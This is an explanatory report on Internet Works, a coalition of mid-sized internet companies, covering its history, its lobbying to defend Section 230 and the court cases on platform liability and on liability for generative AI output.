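# Internet Works: a coalition of mid-sized internet companies and its lobbying on platform and AI liability

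## What Internet Works is and whom it represents

Internet Works is a non-profit US trade association. Its members are internet companies smaller than Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, and the best known include Etsy, Reddit, Pinterest, Tripadvisor and Nextdoor. Sixteen companies and non-profits launched it in December 2020 as a coalition solely to defend Section 230, a 1996 law, and it became a formal business association in early 2024. It now lobbies Congress and federal agencies on content moderation, child safety, privacy, competition, trade and artificial intelligence, and has also used lobbyists in California and Virginia.

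### How Section 230 works

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services two protections. First, courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. A person libelled on a web forum can therefore usually sue only the poster, whereas a person libelled on a newspaper's letters page can sue the newspaper as well as the letter-writer. Second, a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Congress wanted services to moderate, but in 1995 a New York court had held that Prodigy, an early online service, made itself a publisher by policing its message boards.

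Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. Since 2018, another statute, FOSTA, has removed Section 230's protection from certain claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking. Section 230 also does not protect a service from liability for its own words or for material it helped to make unlawful. States can still enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but it overrides those that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption.

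Suppose a guest lies in a review on a travel site, saying that a hotel has bedbugs. The hotel can sue the guest for defamation. A suit against the site will normally fail because the guest wrote the review, even if the hotel complained and the site left it up. If the site deletes the review, the guest has no good claim over the deletion. But if the site's own staff wrote the accusation, for example in a guide to the town's hotels, the hotel can sue the site as it would any other author. And if the guest used a professional's photograph in the review without permission, Section 230 does not cover the photographer's copyright claim.

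The value of Section 230's protection depends partly on how early in a case it takes effect. A company pays far less in legal fees if a lawsuit is dismissed in the first weeks than if it wins after a year of document requests. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from suit. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt's *section 230* page, argued that early dismissal had always been the law's real benefit. His technology-policy blog is a committed defender of the law, but the coalition had also argued from the start that legal costs mattered. A "myths and facts" sheet from Internet Works, which Techdirt's *Coalition Of Internet Companies Who Are Decidedly Not 'Big Tech'* reprinted in December 2020, contended that only the largest organizations could survive the wave of lawsuits that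 a weaker Section 230 might bring.

### The founding in December 2020

The coalition launched on Tuesday 15 December 2020. President Trump had said that he would veto the $740 billion defence bill unless it also eliminated Section 230, according to The Hindu's *Several U.S. tech firms launch coalition to promote key internet law*. Insurance Journal's *Tech Firms Form Coalition to Defend Internet Liability Shield Law* (2020) listed the founding members the next day. They included two marketplaces (eBay and Etsy), two review sites (Tripadvisor and Glassdoor), and four social networks or forums (Reddit, Pinterest, Snap and Nextdoor). Vimeo, Patreon, Medium and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, served people who publish their own work. The other members were Dropbox, GoDaddy and Cloudflare, which sold storage, web addresses and network services, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit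 behind Wikipedia.

The founders' press release, carried in SalesTechStar's *Internet Leaders Launch “Internet Works”*, described an "independent coalition" that would explain to policymakers the "potential unintended consequences of blunt changes to the law". It listed these as less competition, less choice for consumers and weaker moderation. The founders did not rule out reform, but asked for a single comprehensive approach instead of piecemeal bills, and for a thorough bipartisan review of any change. Techdirt reported that this openness worried some supporters of the law, but considered it necessary for the coalition to be included in policy discussions in Washington.

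At this stage Internet Works was hardly an organization. Franklin Square Group, a Washington lobbying firm, registered the coalition with Congress as a new client, effective 1 December 2020, two weeks before the announcement. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* lists the coalition at the firm's own street address and suite, and lists Josh Ackil, the coalition's spokesperson, as one of the firm's lobbyists. The firm also had to name any other entity that put more than $5,000 a quarter into the lobbying and took part in it or directed it. It named 12 of the 16 founders, all but Automattic, Glassdoor, Snap and the Wikimedia Foundation. If all 12 passed that threshold in the same quarter, the coalition raised more than $60,000 that quarter.

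### Why smaller companies wanted their own voice

Many of these companies already shared a lobbying group with the internet giants. The Internet Association launched in 2012 as the "unified voice of the Internet economy", and its 14 founding members included eBay, Expedia and TripAdvisor as well as Amazon, Facebook and Google. Dropbox, Etsy, Pinterest, Reddit and Snapchat had joined by 2015, according to the member list in the association's *Michael M. Beckerman Biography* (2015). Seven of the sixteen founders of Internet Works thus belonged to the same association as Facebook and Google when Congress took up FOSTA.

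The members' interests split on that bill. According to Techdirt, Facebook came to support FOSTA and pressed the Internet Association to do the same, which let Congress present the technology industry as in favour. Masnick recalled talking to smaller members who were "absolutely livid" and believed that Facebook had sacrificed them to protect its market position. This account comes from one blogger with a strong view and relies on conversations with people he does not name, so its claim about Facebook's motive is an allegation. It is easier to believe that the interests of large and small companies differed. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, complained in 2020 that legislators thought only of Facebook and Google when they drafted such bills, although smaller sites lack those companies' resources.

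The Internet Association dissolved in 2021. Axios later attributed this to diverging interests between the largest companies and the rest, especially once competition policy became an issue. Internet Works was already about a year old when the association dissolved, so it was not founded as a replacement. Its founders had already decided that joint representation was not enough on the law they cared about most.

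### The formal association of 2024

In February 2024, Axios reported that Internet Works had become a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business associations. These organizations may lobby freely for their members' trade but may not pay profits out to them. Internet Works (2023) had already described itself as a trade association in a Supreme Court brief in December 2023, and listed its own lawyer, Michael Cheah, on the cover.

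The new board came from the member companies, with Laura Bisesto, Nextdoor's global head of policy and privacy, as chair, Matt Jensen of Indeed as vice chair, Caitlin Brosseau of Tripadvisor as treasurer and Erika Barros of Vimeo as secretary. Franklin Square Group continued to handle federal lobbying. Bisesto told Axios that the group wanted to extend its work from Congress to the states and the courts. She said that many state bills never mention Section 230 but that federal law should preempt them, and that the member companies "don't have huge lobbying teams" to follow fifty legislatures. Yelp's general counsel, Aaron Schur, said he wanted a counterweight because people who discuss the effects of a law tend to have the largest companies in mind.

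Axios put the membership at 18 and named ten: Discord, Dropbox, eBay, Etsy, Expedia Group, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Tripadvisor and Yelp. The board officers add Indeed and Vimeo. Eight of these twelve were founders in 2020, and four (Discord, Expedia, Indeed and Yelp) joined later. The remaining six members are unidentified and may include some of the other eight founders. Cloudflare has probably left, since its list of the trade associations it belongs to includes CCIA but not Internet Works. Glassdoor signed the December 2023 brief under its own name, but so did Nextdoor and Pinterest, which were certainly members, so the signature doesn't show whether Glassdoor was a member.

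The association has grown since. Lot Sixteen, another Washington firm, took on Internet Works as a client in January 2025, and its *Lobbying Registration* refers to "over 20" companies. The dating service Grindr joined in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grindr Joins ‘Middle Tech’ Alliance Backing Industry Protections* (2025). The public records assembled here do not include a complete list for 2026. Lot Sixteen left blank the part of the form where Franklin Square had named 12 funders.

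The association now calls its members "middle tech", which is a relative term. The 2023 brief refers to "small to mid-sized" companies, but it also reports that Indeed has more than 350 million visitors a month and Vimeo has over 300 million users. These companies have very large audiences and comparatively small legal and lobbying departments.

### Leadership and money

When Internet Works became a formal association, it was looking for an executive director. Peter Chandler now acts for it. He signed a joint letter to a California committee on its behalf in March 2026, and VPAP's *Internet Works* entry shows him as its principal contact in the Virginia lobbying register. He also signed Internet Works' *Lobbying Report* (2026) on 20 July 2026, which names him as its only in-house lobbyist. It is a reasonable guess that he is the executive director, but none of these documents states his title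 or start date. The association's own federal lobbying registration took effect in March 2025.

His earlier career is better documented. TechNet's *Peter Chandler* page lists him as the trade association's senior vice president for federal policy and government relations. Before that, he was chief of staff to Mike Michaud, a Democratic congressman from Maine, for 12 years and to Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan for three and a half. Daniel Black, who lobbies for Internet Works at Lot Sixteen, also once ran Dingell's office. The Virginia register gives Chandler's address as Lot Sixteen's suite on K Street, so Internet Works still relies on a hired firm for more than lobbying, much as it did in 2020.

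Official filings show only part of the spending. Lot Sixteen (2026) reported $50,000 in income from Internet Works for April to June 2026. That figure excludes Chandler's own lobbying and any payments the association makes in the states, and multiplying it by four would not give a reliable annual total.

### Beside NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress

Three other associations, all backed by the largest companies, lobby on Section 230 and related bills. One of them, NetChoice, has worked in Washington for more than two decades. *Cleland Declaration* (Cleland, 2026), a statement by NetChoice's general counsel in its suit against a California law on social media feeds for minors, lists Amazon, Google and Meta as members. It also lists Snap, a founder of Internet Works, and eBay, Etsy, Expedia, Nextdoor and Pinterest, five of the ten companies that Axios named as Internet Works members in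 2024.

The board of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) includes people from Google, Apple and Amazon, with Amazon's representative as vice chairman, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* page. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive, launched Chamber of Progress in March 2021 with Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Uber among its first partners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Chamber of Progress differs from the other groups in that its corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto over its positions, according to its self-description in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* profile. At Internet Works, by contrast, executives of member companies held all four board offices in 2024.

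Internet Works has fewer resources than two older bodies, CCIA and NetChoice. It has over 20 members and reports one in-house lobbyist. CCIA is over 50 years old, and its members employ more than 1.6 million people, according to Jones (2026), *CCIA Urges California Appeals Court to Protect Section 230 and Online Innovation*. NetChoice's *About Us* page records that it gained its thirtieth member some years ago and lists a dozen staff, including the director of a litigation centre. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, is on NetChoice's board.

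Internet Works once covered far fewer issues than CCIA, NetChoice or Chamber of Progress. Its 2020 registration listed only "content moderation on the internet". Its July 2026 report lists bills on child safety, app stores, privacy and digital replicas (computer-made likenesses of real people). The report also covers European and British rules for digital markets, digital services taxes and the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. CalMatters' *internetworks* page tracks the group's positions on 14 California bills, on subjects ranging from customer-service chatbots to ticket sales and illicit cannabis. The other groups still have a wider range. CCIA also works on patents, telecoms and visa fees for foreign workers, and NetChoice on data centres, taxation and transport. Chamber of Progress set out to campaign on income inequality and climate change as well as technology policy, according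 to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021).

The groups differ most in method. NetChoice files lawsuits, and its website listed 27 of its own cases in November 2026. That month it challenged a New York law that requires warning messages on websites (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). CCIA joined it as a plaintiff in four of the 27, against Florida and Texas, and also files briefs in other parties' cases. In August 2026 it wrote to a California appeals court in support of Google, which faces age-discrimination claims over targeted advertising. Chamber of Progress writes briefs and letters, including a brief backing NetChoice at the Supreme Court (Chamber of Progress, 2023) and a letter to a Rhode Island committee about a bill on children's online safety (Chamber of Progress, 2026, *Oppose SB 2406*). Internet Works also keeps to briefs, letters, committee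 testimony and meetings with legislators, and no document found for this account shows it bringing a lawsuit. That makes sense for a group of its size, since filing a brief in NetChoice's case costs a fraction of what it costs to bring the case.

### How independent is it?

Internet Works claimed independence in its founding press release, and its membership and funding support that claim fairly well. None of the four largest companies appears among the 16 founders, the 12 funders declared in 2020 or the members identified since. In the 2023 brief, Internet Works affirmed that no party's lawyer had written any of it and that nobody had paid for it except the companies filing it, the association's members and their lawyers. The brief supported NetChoice and CCIA, but Internet Works made an argument that neither would be likely to lead with. It argued that state limits on moderation would hurt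 smaller sites most and might entrench the large companies the states meant to restrain.

Internet Works has personal and commercial ties to the largest companies, but most are old. Franklin Square Group lobbied for the Internet Association until April 2017, according to ProPublica, and the firm's clients in 2011 included Google and Apple, according to Influence Explorer's *Franklin Square Group* profile. Tech Oversight's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a critic's dossier, lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as members in 2022 of TechNet, Chandler's former employer. These ties do not show that a large company directs Internet Works.

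The overlap with NetChoice matters more. Etsy, Pinterest and Nextdoor have belonged both to an association that excludes Google and Meta and to one that includes them, so they can hardly regard the two camps as opponents. The joint letters are consistent with this. i2Coalition's *38 Advocacy Organizations Sign Joint Letter in Defense of Section 230* lists Internet Works, NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress as signatories of a letter for a Senate hearing on the Gonzalez case. The American Civil Liberties Union and the American Library Association also signed, so the letter is weak evidence of closeness to the tech giants. The March 2026 letter on a California digital-replica bill is stronger evidence. CCIA (2026) wrote it on its own letterhead, and the only signatories besides CCIA and Internet Works were TechNet and two California business groups.

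Internet Works appears separate from the largest companies in its funding and board membership, but its positions on liability are close to theirs. App store legislation would be a harder test of its independence, because Apple and Google run app stores that many mid-sized companies depend on, which can put the two groups' commercial interests in conflict. NetChoice campaigns openly against the App Store Freedom Act. Internet Works reported lobbying on the same bill in 2026, and on the Open App Markets Act, but federal lobbying reports do not require a client to state which side it took.

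## Defending Section 230 in Congress and the courts

Internet Works' position on Section 230 is on the public record, unlike its position on app stores. The group has defended the law in a public statement, a joint letter to senators and a Supreme Court brief. It filed another Supreme Court brief on the closely related question of whether states may regulate content moderation.

### Statements to Congress

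The House Energy and Commerce Committee called the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter to a hearing on disinformation on 25 March 2021. The coalition was three months old, and none of its members were witnesses. The day before the hearing, it acknowledged in a statement "the harms that misinformation and extremism present online" (Eggerton, 2021). It told the committee that no single way of moderating suits every site, and that Section 230's flexibility had let companies of all sizes tackle the problems specific to their services. It was particularly worried that changes aimed at the three largest platforms called to the hearing would have unintended consequences for everyone else. CCIA issued a similar warning, and Eggerton's *Reddit, Etsy, Others Defend Sec. 230* carried the subheading "Echo Big Tech arguments".

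The joint letter of 8 March 2023 had 38 signatories and was addressed to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. It was written for the subcommittee's hearing that day, "Platform Accountability: Gonzalez and Reform", held two weeks after the Supreme Court heard the Gonzalez case. In the copy published by the think tank R Street (2023), the signatories wrote that critics portray Section 230 as a shield for a few large companies when it also covers startups, non-profits and individual users. Without it, they expected some sites to screen posts before publication or delete anything that drew a complaint, and others to moderate less to avoid liability. They proposed no amendment. The letter evidently did not persuade the two senators, who both sponsored a repeal bill in December 2025.

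### Who pays for a weaker law

Internet Works' central argument is about legal costs. Section 230 applies to every site that hosts other people's posts, so if Congress narrows it for Facebook, it also narrows it for Nextdoor. More lawsuits then survive the first motion to dismiss. Even if the site wins, it has to pay its lawyers, and a defamation suit costs about as much to defend for a company that earns $10 million a year as for one that earns $100 billion. A company that can't afford to defend itself deletes whatever draws complaints or stops hosting risky material. Its users move to larger sites that can still host that material, so the change helps the large companies it was meant to restrain.

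The largest companies do not want repeal either, but Axios' *Not Big Tech steps up in Washington* (2024) observed that their resources make them much more willing to accept changes.

In *Testimony of Kate Tummarello* (2024), the executive director of Engine, a non-profit that advocates for startups, told a House subcommittee that an average startup at the seed stage, the earliest round of outside investment, has about $55,000 a month for all its expenses. She said defending a lawsuit can cost tens of thousands of dollars even with Section 230, and hundreds of thousands without it, even if the startup wins. Plaintiffs often pay their lawyers a share of any winnings, whereas defendants pay from the first day. At $50,000 with Section 230 and $300,000 without it, round figures within her two ranges, a lawsuit would use up about one month's budget in the first case and more than five months' in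 the second.

Engine has an interest in the answer, and its ranges are wide, but the argument that a weaker law would put sites out of business holds up well for startups. It is weaker for the "middle tech" members of Internet Works, most of which passed the seed stage long ago. One $300,000 case would not trouble Etsy or Pinterest, so their risk lies in the number of cases. Tripadvisor carries more than a billion ratings, reviews and other contributions. If one in ten million led to a lawsuit, the company would face 100 suits, costing $5 million to $30 million in total. That would hurt, but Tripadvisor has annual revenue above $1 billion and would survive it.

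Tummarello also described Section 230 as a faster way to reach an "inevitable legal conclusion", since courts would rarely hold a site liable for its users' speech anyway. She gave the example of a startup that hosts accessibility reviews of public places. A wheelchair user writes that a restaurant has no accessible toilet, and the restaurant threatens to sue. She is probably right that the restaurant would lose under any sensible law.

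People who want to repeal Section 230 point to other cases. *Sunset Section 230 Introduced*, from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, describes a 12-year-old girl whom a convicted predator groomed through Snapchat into producing sexual images of herself. Her suit against Snap, a founder of Internet Works, failed in 2023. It is far from clear that she would have lost if a court had examined what Snap could have done to detect the abuse. Early dismissal saves legal fees, but it may defeat plaintiffs like her who could otherwise have won. The dispute therefore depends on how many of the claims that Section 230 blocks would have failed anyway, and neither side offers a count.

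Some critics would rather narrow the law than abolish it. Issue One, a group that campaigns for changes to social media, welcomed the 2025 repeal bill but called for "targeted and surgical reform". An exception for child sexual abuse, for instance, need not affect restaurant reviews. But plaintiffs can word their complaints to fit an exception, and a site must then pay to argue that the exception doesn't apply. Careful drafting can reduce that cost, so the cost is a better argument against vague exceptions than against all exceptions.

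### Gonzalez v. Google

In November 2015 Islamic State attackers in Paris killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student. Her family sued Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets certain acts of terrorism. They alleged that YouTube had hosted the group's recruitment videos and that its algorithms had recommended them to users likely to be receptive. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, and the family appealed to the Supreme Court.

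The justices agreed to decide a question that SIIA (2023), a software trade association, summarized as whether Section 230 protects a site that makes targeted recommendations of other people's material, or covers only traditional editorial functions such as deciding whether to display or withdraw it. The family argued that when YouTube recommends a video someone else made, it sends its own message telling the user to watch it. The federal government partly agreed. It also wrote, in a single paragraph, that Section 230 should not bar product liability claims against online marketplaces, even where an outside seller writes the listing. That paragraph arguably threatened Etsy and eBay more directly than the arguments about terrorism did.

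Internet Works filed an amicus brief supporting Google in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Etsy, Glassdoor, Pinterest, Roblox, Scribd, Skillshare, Tripadvisor and Vimeo joined it, according to the docket in Certpool's *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC*. According to NetChoice's *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the coalition argued that in defamation law a person "publishes" a statement by passing it to even one recipient, so a site that selects a post for one user is publishing it. Every act of publishing also implies a recommendation, just as a newspaper that prints a letter suggests that the letter is worth reading. If an implied recommendation removed Section 230's protection, hardly any publishing decision would be protected.

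The nine signatories also predicted that if Google lost, small platforms would close and users might become liable. They said minors would find sexually explicit material more easily if sites had to treat all lawful content neutrally. These forecasts are weaker than the legal argument. The last one, for example, assumes that sites would almost entirely stop ranking content, when they might instead remove more of it.

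Several companies linked to Internet Works filed separate briefs. Reddit filed with some of its volunteer moderators and pointed out that Section 230 protects users as well as companies, which matters on a site where users vote posts up and down. Yelp sided with Google on Section 230 for its own reasons. It told the Court that it competes with Google in local search and supports antitrust actions against it, but that its own software for recommending reviews needed the same protection.

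On 18 May 2023 the Supreme Court resolved Gonzalez v. Google without interpreting Section 230. The same day it decided Twitter v. Taamneh, in which a victim's family made nearly identical claims over an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The justices unanimously held that merely providing a widely available service, which terrorists also used, did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack. The Gonzalez complaint appeared to fail for the same reason, so the Court declined to decide whether Section 230 would also have blocked it. It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back.

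Twitter had proposed this route in its own brief. NetChoice counted 47 briefs on Google's side, but the Court did not adopt any of their readings of Section 230. Internet Works avoided the ruling it feared, though nothing in the decision suggests its brief was the reason.

### The Texas and Florida moderation laws

Internet Works returned to the Supreme Court in December 2023, when NetChoice and CCIA were challenging two state laws passed in 2021. The Texas law barred large sites from removing posts for the viewpoint they expressed. The Florida law restricted the moderation of political candidates and media companies, among other things. The challenge rested on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. Internet Works filed one brief in both cases with eight companies: Glassdoor, Indeed, Mozilla, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Tripadvisor, Tumblr and Vimeo.

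In much of the brief, Internet Works argued that the laws reached beyond the giants, such as Facebook and Twitter, that the states said they were regulating. Texas's law applied to sites with 50 million users in the United States, and Florida's used thresholds of 100 million users worldwide and $100 million in annual revenue. Sites for jobs, travel and local news could meet these thresholds. An exemption for small companies would not settle the group's objections to new laws, because many of its members have audiences too large to qualify.

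Internet Works argued that smaller sites may employ a few dozen moderators, while Facebook and YouTube have tens of thousands. Smaller sites also depend on moderation to stand out. Nextdoor confines national politics to groups that users choose to join, and Indeed refuses advertisements for unpaid internships. If every site had to follow the same rules, users would have little reason to choose a smaller one over a rival with a bigger audience.

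The brief's best-known example involves Reddit. Volunteer moderators of a Star Trek forum expelled a user who had called Wesley Crusher, a teenage character, a "soy boy", and in 2022 the user sued Reddit under the Texas law. The case shows how easily someone can turn a petty moderation decision into a claim about viewpoint. It is weaker evidence that such lawsuits are ruinously expensive, because the user sued in a Texas justice court, which handles small claims.

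On 1 July 2024, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to vacate both lower-court judgments because neither appeals court had properly considered the full range of services and functions that the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion cited Etsy's display of customer reviews as an example of a function the lower courts might need to consider. The breadth that Internet Works had stressed thus became a reason for more litigation instead of a quick victory. But the majority also came close to what Internet Works wanted, writing that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles and curates a feed of other people's posts, and that Texas could not override those choices merely to achieve a better balance of views.

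It soon also worked against platforms. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, let part of a suit against TikTok proceed. The suit concerned the death of a 10-year-old girl who had attempted a "blackout challenge" after the app recommended a video of it. The judges reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not protect the platform from liability for it, because the law covers only other people's speech.

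Internet Works had made arguments that could be used for both halves of that reasoning. In Gonzalez it treated recommendation as part of publishing someone else's words. In the 2023 brief it wrote that Pinterest's feed conveys the message "this is what we think you'll like". The two positions are compatible, since a newspaper editor who selects letters both expresses a judgement and publishes other people's words. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a site as the publisher of those words. The Third Circuit rejected that argument, and the Supreme Court has not yet settled the question.

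### Bills to end Section 230 on a fixed date

While the courts argued over Section 230's scope, the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Democrat Frank Pallone, proposed ending it. Their May 2024 draft would have let the law expire in a little over 18 months, a deadline meant to bring technology companies to the negotiating table. Pallone went further in Communications Daily's *House Commerce Hears Section 230 Proposal*, saying he hoped for enough support "to just repeal it". Tummarello replied that a deadline would discourage the industry's fiercest critics from negotiating, because they would get what they wanted by refusing to agree on a replacement.

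Two more bills followed in December 2025. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, proposed to repeal Section 230 after 31 December 2026, according to eco, the German internet industry association. The next day Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which has ten sponsors, five Republicans and five Democrats, and was referred to the Commerce Committee. It would repeal the law two years after enactment so that people harmed online could sue, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

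In Office of Senator Lindsey Graham's *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025), Graham based his case for the bill on "giant social media platforms" that earn billions from advertising. Repeal would also remove the protection from Tripadvisor and a neighbourhood message board. Internet Works has complained about this mismatch between the companies criticised and those affected since 2021, but it has made no known public statement on either bill. TechNet made the argument instead, saying that repeal would "disproportionately harm entrepreneurs". Internet Works may have fought the bills in private. Lot Sixteen's *2nd Quarter* (2026) report lists "Section 230" among the subjects on which the firm lobbied Congress, the White House and the Federal Communications Commission for the group. The report names four other bills but not the Senate repeal bill.

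### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026

A court may have done more than any of these bills to weaken the protection that smaller companies value. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed more than 3,000 lawsuits accusing social media companies of designing addictive products for young people to go forward, Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported. Meta and TikTok brought the appeal, but the defendants in the wider litigation include Snap and Discord, which have both belonged to Internet Works, and Roblox, which joined its Gonzalez brief.

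The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred some claims about the design of Meta's platforms and let others proceed, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately. Federal courts normally allow an appeal only after a final judgment, but they make an exception for a ruling that settles a question conclusively, is separate from the merits of the case and could not be corrected by a later appeal. A ruling that denies an official immunity from suit can qualify, because the immunity exists to spare the official a trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gives the same kind of immunity, since it provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law.

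The three judges disagreed. In the opinion, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (available on FindLaw), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read those words as ordinary preemption of conflicting state law. She wrote that when Congress wants to spare someone a trial, it says so explicitly, as it has in an antitrust statute. Section 230 provides a defence against liability, which an appeals court can enforce after judgment. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have directly decided the point, reached the same conclusion in 2016.

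Defenders of Section 230 were dismayed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cited a 2008 decision in which a larger panel of the same court said the law should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles". In *Section 230 stories*, Masnick and Beadon relay an objection from Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the law, that Congress added the "no cause of action" wording late in the drafting precisely to prevent litigation. That is a serious point against Nguyen's account, which treats the addition as minor. *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, presented the result as a setback for the technology giants. EPIC had supported the plaintiffs, who can face years of delay when a company appeals early.

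The ruling is narrower than some fear. A judge can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230 or give a company permission to appeal early. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Silicon Valley, had never held that companies had a right to an immediate appeal, and they have now lost the chance to establish one there.

For example, suppose a hotel sues a travel site over a guest's review alleging bedbugs. If the judge applies Section 230 and dismisses the suit, the site spends perhaps $50,000, just as before. But if the judge wrongly decides that the site's ranking of reviews makes it partly responsible, the site can no longer insist on an immediate appeal. It must hand over documents, let the hotel's lawyers question its staff, ask again for judgment without a trial, and perhaps go through one. If it wins on appeal two or three years later, it owes the hotel nothing, but it has spent $300,000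 and usually can't recover its fees.

A company like Tripadvisor could absorb that. If judges made this mistake in ten of the 100 imaginary suits described earlier, the extra cost would be $2.5 million. A startup with $55,000 a month would struggle to reach the appeal. The hotel's lawyers would know this and could offer to drop the case if the site took down the review, and even a site certain of its legal position would have good reason to agree.

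## Liability for AI: generative models, digital replicas and SB 1047

Section 230 protects a travel site from a lawsuit over a guest's bedbug review because the guest wrote it. Suppose the site uses generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, to condense 400 reviews into one paragraph, with a sentence stating that the hotel has bedbugs. Because no guest wrote that sentence, the hotel's lawyers will argue that the site did.

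### Who supplies the words of an AI system?

Section 230 protects services from liability for material from "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the material. A user and a service can therefore both be providers of the same passage, and a service that helped create it loses its protection.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that they opposed extending it to AI chatbots, according to Brown Political Review, though their view 27 years after the law passed does not bind courts. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same year, during a Supreme Court argument, that the law would not protect chatbots, GZERO Media reported. Some companies may agree. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had not raised Section 230 in a lawsuit over its product, and one observer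 told Fortune in 2025 that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence would probably fail. However, defendants leave out arguments for many reasons.

The case for coverage is that a chatbot writes nothing until someone types a prompt, and it draws on text that other people wrote. If a user asks for a nasty story about a neighbour and posts the result, the user looks like the author and the AI like a word processor. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in 2003, when it protected a dating site whose questionnaire had shaped a fake profile of an actress. The argument works well for software that tidies a user's sentences, but it is weak when the AI adds a false accusation that nobody typed.

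A federal trial court in northern California made roughly that distinction on 24 March 2026, in two lawsuits over scam advertisements on Facebook. The scammers persuaded people to buy Chinese penny stocks, then sold their own shares at the inflated price. In Bouck v. Meta, the victims alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates more text, images and video around an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had provided the inspiration, but the language "is still the creation of Meta". In Suddeth v. Meta, the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements more widely. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had made the content.

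The Bouck victims' success lasted only until June, when Seeborg dismissed their case too. He reasoned that if Meta had made the false statements that led them to buy shares, they had a securities claim, and a 1998 federal law bars such suits under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. Eric Goldman, a law professor who covered the rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), said plaintiffs often get around Section 230 and then lose on something else. That fits the industry's claim that Section 230 mostly speeds up defeats that would come anyway. Here the defeat took eleven more weeks and one more motion, an expense Meta could easily afford.

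Goldman suggested that Bouck could be read to mean that Section 230 protects little AI output beyond word-for-word repetition of existing material. Bouck is one trial judge's decision, made at a stage when courts assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and it does not bind other judges. But it follows Forrest v. Meta, a 2024 decision from the same court on tools that optimize advertisements. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts both with Ryan v. X Corp., in which the same court held in December 2024 that a site keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts.

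In July 2026, two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson wrote that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the first motion to dismiss, according to the firm's summary, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Together with the Ninth Circuit's August ruling on appeals, that trend would hurt smaller companies most.

### AI features and S. 1993

For most known members of Internet Works, AI is one feature among many, and their exposure to liability depends on what it does. If the travel site's AI hides fake reviews, Ryan suggests that Section 230 still applies. Suddeth supports the site if an algorithm ranks the reviews. The written summary is the risky feature, because under Seeborg's reasoning the site helped create it. The site could not avoid liability by showing that a guest had complained of bedbugs, since a person who repeats a libel is normally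 liable for it too. Displaying short quotations from guests instead would be safer but a little less useful.

Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), introduced in 2023, would have treated all these features much more alike by removing the protection from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. CCIA joined more than a dozen other groups in a letter against the bill that December. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that the bill was so broad that "even predictive text" could lead to litigation. If a guest wrote the bedbug review but accepted a phrase that the site's text box suggested, the hotel could argue that the site had lost its protection for the whole review. Schruers added that the mere possibility that a post was produced with AI could draw a service into an expensive case.

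He was right about the wording, but a narrower bill could avoid the problem by removing protection only from what the AI itself composed. Bouck already comes close to that rule. A company can therefore oppose S. 1993 without opposing liability for AI output.

No document found for this report shows that Internet Works opposed the bill, though it had good reason to. CCIA's announcement of the letter does not list the other signatories. None of the documents found states Internet Works' own position on whether Section 230 covers AI output. The bill did not become law.

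### The letter on digital replicas

The clearest record of Internet Works' view on AI liability is the CCIA-led letter sent to a California Senate committee on 27 March 2026, three days after the Bouck ruling. The letter concerned SB 1142, the Digital Dignity Act, introduced by Senator Josh Becker (D-Menlo Park). In *Senator Becker Introduces Digital Dignity Act to Protect Californians*, his office presented the bill as protection against AI-generated impersonation, with new standards for large platforms that create and host such material.

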